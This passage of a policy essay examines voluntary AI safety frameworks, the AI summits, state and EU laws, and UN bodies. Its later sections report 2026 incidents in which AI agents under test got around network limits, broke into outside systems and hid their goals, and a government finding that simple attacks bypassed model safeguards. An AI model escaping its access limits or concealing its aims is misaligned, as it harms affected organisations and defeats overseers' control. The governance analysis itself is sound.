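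The companies' published frameworks were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the Seoul commitments had asked companies to do this. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't only reflect the harshness of holding a young field to aviation's standards.

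Nobody has a good count of how many companies keep to their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies are complying and proposes that outsiders check. The Future of Life Institute, which had to rely partly on the companies' own answers, lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as mostly in operation and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

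The most important promise some companies made was to pause on their own if a model came close to their red lines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow down or pause, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. This would require an international agreement of the kind the White House says it totally rejects.

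### Two complaints about the summits

Most criticism of the summits is that they achieve little. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that the New Delhi meeting had too many participants and agendas to produce a meaningful agreement, and that experts and small groups of countries should work out solutions first. It still accepted that "an imperfect summit is better than no summit at all". Amnesty International had urged governments to put binding and enforceable regulation at the centre of the Paris summit. Both criticisms could be right even if the summits made nothing worse.

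The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, went further, writing before the New Delhi summit that giving legitimacy to voluntary schemes "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as usual. It also asked whether the summits distract campaigners from national and local fights where they have more influence. The first point is about false reassurance, while the second is closer to pre-emption, because campaigners can waste a year preparing for a summit even if they don't believe it will do any good.

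The complaints that summits achieve little and that they create false reassurance are hard to reconcile. If everyone can see that summits achieve little, the summits are unlikely to reassure many people. The American and British refusals in Paris were major news, and Chatham House published its doubts while delegates were still arriving in New Delhi. The two complaints could both be right if experts notice the failures and the public remembers only that leaders met.

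Sunak wanted to reassure people. He told the Bletchley summit that leaders had come to seize AI's opportunities "while giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". A week earlier he had said that people need not be "losing sleep" about AI, BusinessCloud reported. In New Delhi, by contrast, Kratsios complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". If he was right, modest bodies were making people more worried about AI, but neither man measured public opinion.

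### Voluntary measures as an argument against law

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and then passed no AI law, but the summit can't have caused the decision not to rush to regulate, because Sunak announced it before the summit opened. He argued that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view overly bleak in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). The Institute for Government, a think tank, attributed the policy to the government's enthusiasm for AI's opportunities.

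It may have helped to prolong that decision. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, Sunak's government said it would consider binding rules if, among other things, it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. This made the voluntary measures part of the government's official case for waiting. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's promise not to rush but also wanted effective governance at home to match the summit.

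The Labour government that took office in July 2024 treated the same voluntary measures as a reason to legislate. It had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and that autumn the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make their voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers then kept postponing the bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025. Press reports attributed the delay to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration and a dispute over copyright. I know of no minister who said the summits had made the bill unnecessary.

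The clearest attempt to replace a law with a voluntary scheme came from within the EU. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed removing binding rules for general-purpose models from the draft AI Act. Companies would instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct, which could follow principles the G7 had just agreed. Critics would have a clear example of pre-emption if the other governments and the European Parliament had accepted, but they refused, and the final Act included binding rules.

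American companies have made similar arguments. In an August 2025 letter quoted by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, not to duplicate the work on AI safety that Washington and allied democracies were already doing. The company suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreement would have been voluntary, so OpenAI was directly asking California to accept a modest measure in place of a state law. Newsom signed the law the next month.

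More often, opponents of state AI laws have warned about a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, slower innovation and competition with China, without relying on voluntary commitments. Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to set up, has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, including compulsory safety testing before release. Its backers would have the same reasons to spend that money without the Bletchley summit.

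In September 2024, Newsom had used the false-reassurance argument against a binding bill. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, partly because he thought its focus on large models could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection can be raised against almost any partial measure, including the binding kind that critics of modest bodies want.

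### Public opinion before and after the summits

Demand for AI regulation in Britain rose between two surveys, one taken before the Bletchley summit and one after. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 people in the winter of 2022–23, and 3,500 in late 2024, what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62 to 72 per cent. If the summits had reassured many people, demand for regulation should have fallen afterwards, or at least risen more slowly.

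In the United States, the Pew Research Center has regularly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in late 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but before the Bletchley summit. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Most Americans probably never noticed the summits, and concern about a new technology often levels off without any help from governments, so the summits probably did not stop concern from rising further, though a critic could say they did.

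These polls rule out a large fall in demand but not a small effect. The margin of error on the British change is at least 2 points, and much else changed between the surveys, including the rapid spread of chatbots. If Bletchley had lowered support for regulation by 2 points while everything else raised it by 12, the surveys would show the same result. An effect of that size would also be consistent with the survey experiments on voluntary action. Counts of news stories would not help much, since coverage of any summit rises during the event and falls afterward.

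### From company frameworks to law

Defenders can point to safety frameworks, which began as voluntary company policies and within about two years were a legal requirement in California and part of the EU's system for regulating the most capable models.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The signatories in Seoul had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations. The legislature noted in the bill's findings that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough, so reporting had to become mandatory.

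The sponsors made the same argument. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, said in 2024 that SB 1047 asked large AI companies to do what they had already committed to doing. After the veto, he said that voluntary commitments were not enforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores also presented his Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as a way to hold companies to their existing promises. Bengio had already said in Seoul that he welcomed the companies' commitments but that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

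By publishing their frameworks, companies also sent the kind of signal Denicolò described, because they could then hardly claim that writing one was ruinous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and took no public position on SB 53, but in 2026 both companies endorsed a frontier AI safety bill in Illinois.

Officials drew up the EU's code of practice under the AI Act, which required them to take international approaches into account. The code's safety chapter calls for a framework with risk tiers, similar to what the Seoul commitments describe. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The summits had little influence on the Act's legal duties, however, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021 and the Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models five months before the Bletchley summit.

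| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Given to the EU's AI Office |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company, which must justify them |
| Must the company stop if it can't control the risk? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
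| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the Act |

The summits deserve less credit than this sequence suggests. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already required a written safety protocol. He could have taken the idea from the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. The Seoul summit helped spread the practice of publishing them from three companies to twelve, and gave bill sponsors a list of signatures to quote. That probably made the later laws easier to pass, but California would have had a bill without the summit.

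The laws add some things the voluntary promises lacked. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but California and New York now set deadlines for doing so. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the EU code, which would require it to give the AI Office one for any model that poses systemic risk.

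A critic can reply that the voluntary frameworks also limited what the laws demanded, though industry lobbying and Newsom's veto are simpler explanations. Companies promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. SB 53 is itself much milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. Lawmakers may have settled for disclosure because companies were already disclosing, much as people in Tingley and Tomz's experiment treated a low pledge as a sufficient target. But lawmakers would have faced the same lobbying if the frameworks had never existed.

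SB 53 also leaves the content of a framework largely to the company. A developer that breaks its own rules can be fined, but it may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. The company attributed the change to competition and the lack of government action, and the timing alone does not show that the law contributed.

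## Testing institutes and UN bodies through the incidents of 2026

California and New York passed their AI laws without a major accident prompting them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into computer systems outside those companies, the kind of event that defenders of modest bodies say such bodies exist for. By then Britain's testing institute was more than two and a half years old, while the UN's scientific panel had had members for only five months.

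### What a voluntary test can settle

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer lets it. Leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major models before and after release. Companies still decide when to give access. *Time* reported in 2025 that Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

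The institutes withhold some results to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping attackers. In May 2024 the British institute reported that simple attacks could get past the safeguards of five models, which it gave colour names such as Red and Purple without naming the companies that made them. Results can also come out after a model's release. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, but did not publish their report until 19 November.

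Unlike the two institutes, the EU's AI Office can order a company to restrict a model, but that power comes from the AI Act, not from its membership of the institutes' network.

A test could easily give false reassurance if companies presented it as a certificate. Anthropic was more careful when it announced the upgraded Claude. It mentioned the joint government test, then gave its own conclusion that its existing safeguards were still adequate, though a hurried reader could attribute that conclusion to the governments. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had had little time. When Britain founded its institute, it said the institute did not aim to declare any system safe.

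Ministers have made larger claims for the institute than for any single test. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), the UK government told the UN Security Council that there was "only one way forward", which was resilience, and named its institute first among the means of achieving it. The statement included no claim that any model had passed a test or that the world needed no rules, but a listener might still conclude that Britain had the problem under control.

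Voluntary tests catch real faults. In 2025 the American institute found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A critic who wants to abolish such testing would have to show that the harm from delaying stronger action outweighs the benefit of fixes like these.

Some experts on testing have warned against relying on it alone. In September 2026 more than 100 experts, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, with the same access as senior employees and full control over what they write. According to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026), their letter describes such evaluations as a complement to wider outside oversight,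 not "a replacement for" it.

### The UN bodies' first months

UN Secretary-General António Guterres originally had a stronger body in mind. ThePrint reported that in July 2023 he backed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The atomic agency carries out inspections, and the aviation body sets standards and audits compliance. Governments chose a panel most like the climate one, which does not inspect, set standards or audit compliance.

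Guterres's own advisory body had considered an international AI agency. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it decided against recommending one for the time being, but said that governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. Critics can read this as delaying stronger action, and defenders as a plan for escalation. The report did not define "more serious", so nobody can say whether the events of 2026 met that condition.

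The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) welcomed the report as evidence of an urgent need for guardrails. They pointed to its findings on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They are not neutral, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel in 2023.

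In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the report's definition of AI, which does not mention people. The OECD's 2019 definition described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", while the panel's describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio feared that governments would copy the panel's definition into their policies and lose sight of the companies that make the systems. Salvaggio acknowledged that elsewhere in the report, the panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

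At the Dialogue, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund, a network for building AI skills and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these limits what a developer may build. Tony Oweke, who helped create the panel and the Dialogue, complained to Stokel-Walker that companies kept asking governments to cooperate on safety but had failed to show up in any meaningful way when the UN discussed it.

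Governments plan to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies, during the UN General Assembly session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. That is probably why it is unclear whether the review of the two bodies will fall in 2027 or 2028.

### The break-in and who investigated it

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work got around limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

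There were other such cases. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems four times during similar tests, and Google's Gemini hacked three websites during a test in May. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

No international body had the right to investigate. OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on all three for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. If OpenAI had refused outsiders access to its records, the panel would have had little evidence beyond what Hugging Face could see from its side.

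The break-in also exposed a gap in voluntary testing. Institutes mostly examine models that companies are preparing to release, and the American scheme of June 2026 covers the same stage. These agents did their damage during OpenAI's own training and evaluations, so even a compulsory pre-release review with the power to block a launch could have come too late.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel saw two lessons in the incident, that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The brief probably worked against false reassurance among people who read it, much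 as the correction in the carbon tax experiments did by telling respondents how much of the problem remained.

But the panel cannot prescribe policy, so the brief reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, without recommending any of them. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief pointed governments in the wrong direction. They said the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do. On their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They accused the panel of treating misconduct as a technical problem, and wanted governments to hold OpenAI liable under existing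 law.

This danger differs from false reassurance because a government could be alarmed by the brief and still spend two years funding alignment research instead of making companies pay for harm. But the brief only partly supports the critics. It attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and access, and it discusses liability, while noting that it can be hard to prove causation or decide what counts as reasonable care.

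### The response from September to November

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI developers to slow down, or "pace the frontier", until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

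The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in late September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story, counts 135 leaders, but both figures are about two thirds of the speakers. Many speakers were also concerned with access to AI, so the total does not measure support for limits.

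Some governments did ask for stronger action. More than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a new institution with UN backing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Their countries spanned four continents but did not include the United States or China (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight*, 2026).

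On 23 September, at France's invitation, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and licences for frontier AI. Altman asked for common standards and quick incident reports. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

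Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The incidents had not changed the American position. Kratsios had rejected a global framework in New Delhi in February, and IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that another official, Jacob Helberg, had done so on 25 June. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

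Three days later, the two powers nevertheless announced a channel for handling AI incidents, with a first dialogue on AI planned for November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the wider summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The channel is another modest measure, but it connects the two governments whose agreement matters most, and they set it up without using any of the international AI bodies.

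| Date in 2026 | Response | Existing body involved | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | METR's investigation | None | Independent evidence |
| 21 September | Thematic brief | UN panel | Assessment and options |
| 22 September | Call by 21 countries | Timed for the General Assembly | Proposal for mandatory testing |
| 23 September | Meeting on AI safety | Security Council, with the panel's co-chair as a speaker | Debate |
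| 26 September | US–China incident channel | None | A line of communication |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit on AI safety | UN as co-host | Call for investment |

The Bridgetown summit, in Barbados, shows how a meeting with broad participation can move away from setting limits on AI. At the closing press conference, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's formal call to action was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Poorer countries have good reasons to want computing power, and organizers who need their support will tend to offer it.

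Earlier in November, a group of governments issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and says no single state, company or organisation can manage them alone. The Bletchley signatories said something similar in 2023.

Some national governments went further. Australia, for example, published a consultation paper proposing to legally require companies to report rogue AI incidents. If the proposal becomes law, Australian officials won't have to rely on companies' goodwill to learn of such incidents. None of the international proposals had achieved as much by the end of November.

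### What the existing bodies contributed

Having the panel already in place saved time. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 and approved its 40 members 170 days later. If governments had started from nothing in July 2026 and moved at the same speed, they would have approved the members of a new panel around the turn of the year. The existing panel published its assessment about two months after the break-in, in time for the General Assembly.

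It's less clear that the time saved made any difference. METR had already reported, and governments could have read its findings without a UN panel. Bengio didn't need the panel to get a hearing either, because he had briefed the Security Council in September 2025, before the panel had any members, as chair of the scientific report that began at Bletchley. The panel's distinctive contribution was its membership, which came from every region and was voted in by the General Assembly. A government suspicious of an American evaluator or a British-backed report therefore had less reason to dismiss the brief. It is unknown whether this persuaded any such government.

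The Dialogue contributed even less to the response. It held its only session of the year in early July and won't meet again until 2027, so governments took the subject to the Security Council, which dates from 1945. The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. A new forum that meets once a year is badly suited to an emergency. Those who defend the UN bodies as a place to meet in a crisis should probably want a way to convene the Dialogue at short notice.

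The government testing institutes are harder to assess because any work they did behind the scenes got little attention in the public debate. The panel's account of the break-in drew on METR and the two companies. The institutes may have helped by training people and developing methods that others used. But the main outside investigator was a private organisation with no government mandate, which weakens the argument that only a standing public body can have experts ready.

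### Whether anyone called the bodies sufficient

The United States, the main opponent of binding rules, told the Council through Kratsios that it was taking its own steps to make progress safe and that nothing justified a pause or new global structures, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Critics would expect opponents of binding rules to point instead to the panel and the Dialogue and say that the UN was already dealing with the problem.

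National measures therefore seem more likely than international ones to pre-empt stronger action. In September, Trump brought a number of AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. The same month, several of the industry's leaders were asking for outside oversight. The administration can now point to the agreement when it faces demands for a law. But it had opposed binding international rules long before the agreement, which may therefore not have blocked any stronger measure that was available.

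Guterres treated the UN bodies as a reason to do more. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he told the Security Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to verify risks and a framework with independent oversight. As head of the UN, he had an obvious interest in saying so. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the one-year target.

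Pressure for stronger action thus rose sharply when the number of modest AI bodies was at its highest. This rules out the crudest version of the critics' claim, that a panel and a few summits are enough to keep everyone quiet, but few critics would go that far. Reassurance may still have had an effect, because the break-in was alarming enough to raise demand on its own. Without the UN bodies, 30 countries might have called for mandatory tests instead of 21, or only ten.

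The defenders' case has the same problem. The panel made an assessment available sooner, but no government had used it to pass a binding limit by late November. A window for action can stay open for a year or more, so it's too early to conclude that governments have missed this one.

### Arguments for building on weak institutions

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that a powerful new AI institution faced two kinds of obstacle. Rivalry between states makes governments unwilling to cooperate, and existing international institutions work so badly that cooperation is hard even when governments want it. They thought it more realistic to improve the coordination and capacity of the "regime complex", the loose collection of overlapping bodies that already deals with AI.

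Events in 2026 fit their diagnosis quite well. Coalitions of willing countries, the US–China channel and the UN bodies developed in parallel, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests they might eventually meet within the UN. Better coordination could help, for example if all three adopted one definition of an AI incident, but it would do little to change the American refusal to accept global governance, which comes from the first obstacle. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that persuading Washington to invest political capital in the UN was "an extremely uphill task".

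Others would start with a narrow job that countries cannot do well alone. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who attended the Dialogue, suggested incident monitoring. An AI agent can cross several borders in an afternoon, and no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. An incident register would also give a stronger regime something to build on, as the acid rain monitoring network did. The information systems expert Stan Karanasios wanted a more ambitious body, modelled on the aviation and atomic agencies. Karanasios thought that even "an imperfect instrument" would be better than trusting AI companies to behave well, Human Resources Director reported. That is true if trusting companies is the only alternative, but critics of modest bodies think a better instrument could be created instead.

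Haydn Belfield proposed four institutions for frontier AI in a 2025 paper, starting with law rather than a weak international body. Countries would first regulate frontier developers at home, for example by requiring risk assessments and approval before release. An international agency would then check that each country's regulation met a common standard. Third, a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation failed the check. The fourth institution would be a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies, to develop frontier AI.

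Belfield's plan is closer to the sequential approach that Downs recommended than to the growth of a modest body. The chip agreement would give outsiders a reason to join, as the ban on trade in CFCs did. But the plan depends on American regulation and on American control over chip exports, so it would be very hard to start under an administration that does not want to regulate AI. The existing institutes might still help set the common standard if a later administration changed course.

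### The case for binding limits first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to skip the modest stage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they called for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, with monitoring of the chips needed to train it. They expect the first such system to kill everyone, so there would be no chance to strengthen an existing body afterwards. If they are right, the defenders' plan, in which a modest body survives until a crisis prompts stronger action, is useless against the worst risk. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that less capable systems can give a warning that people survive, though the panel said this does not guarantee control over the next systems.

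Tucker and colleagues also want to hold developers accountable now, but for nearly the opposite reason. They consider catastrophic risk scientifically contested and think ordinary liability for corporate misconduct is enough to justify action. Their approach needs no treaty, and a court could apply it to an incident like the break-in without waiting for governments to agree on what loss of control means.

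People can support binding limits without opposing modest bodies. Bengio argued for licensing while co-chairing the UN panel, and told the Security Council that companies could choose to slow down. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. Joining the advisory panel doesn't seem to have made either co-chair satisfied with advice alone, but both already held strong views, so they are a poor guide to how the panel affects other people.
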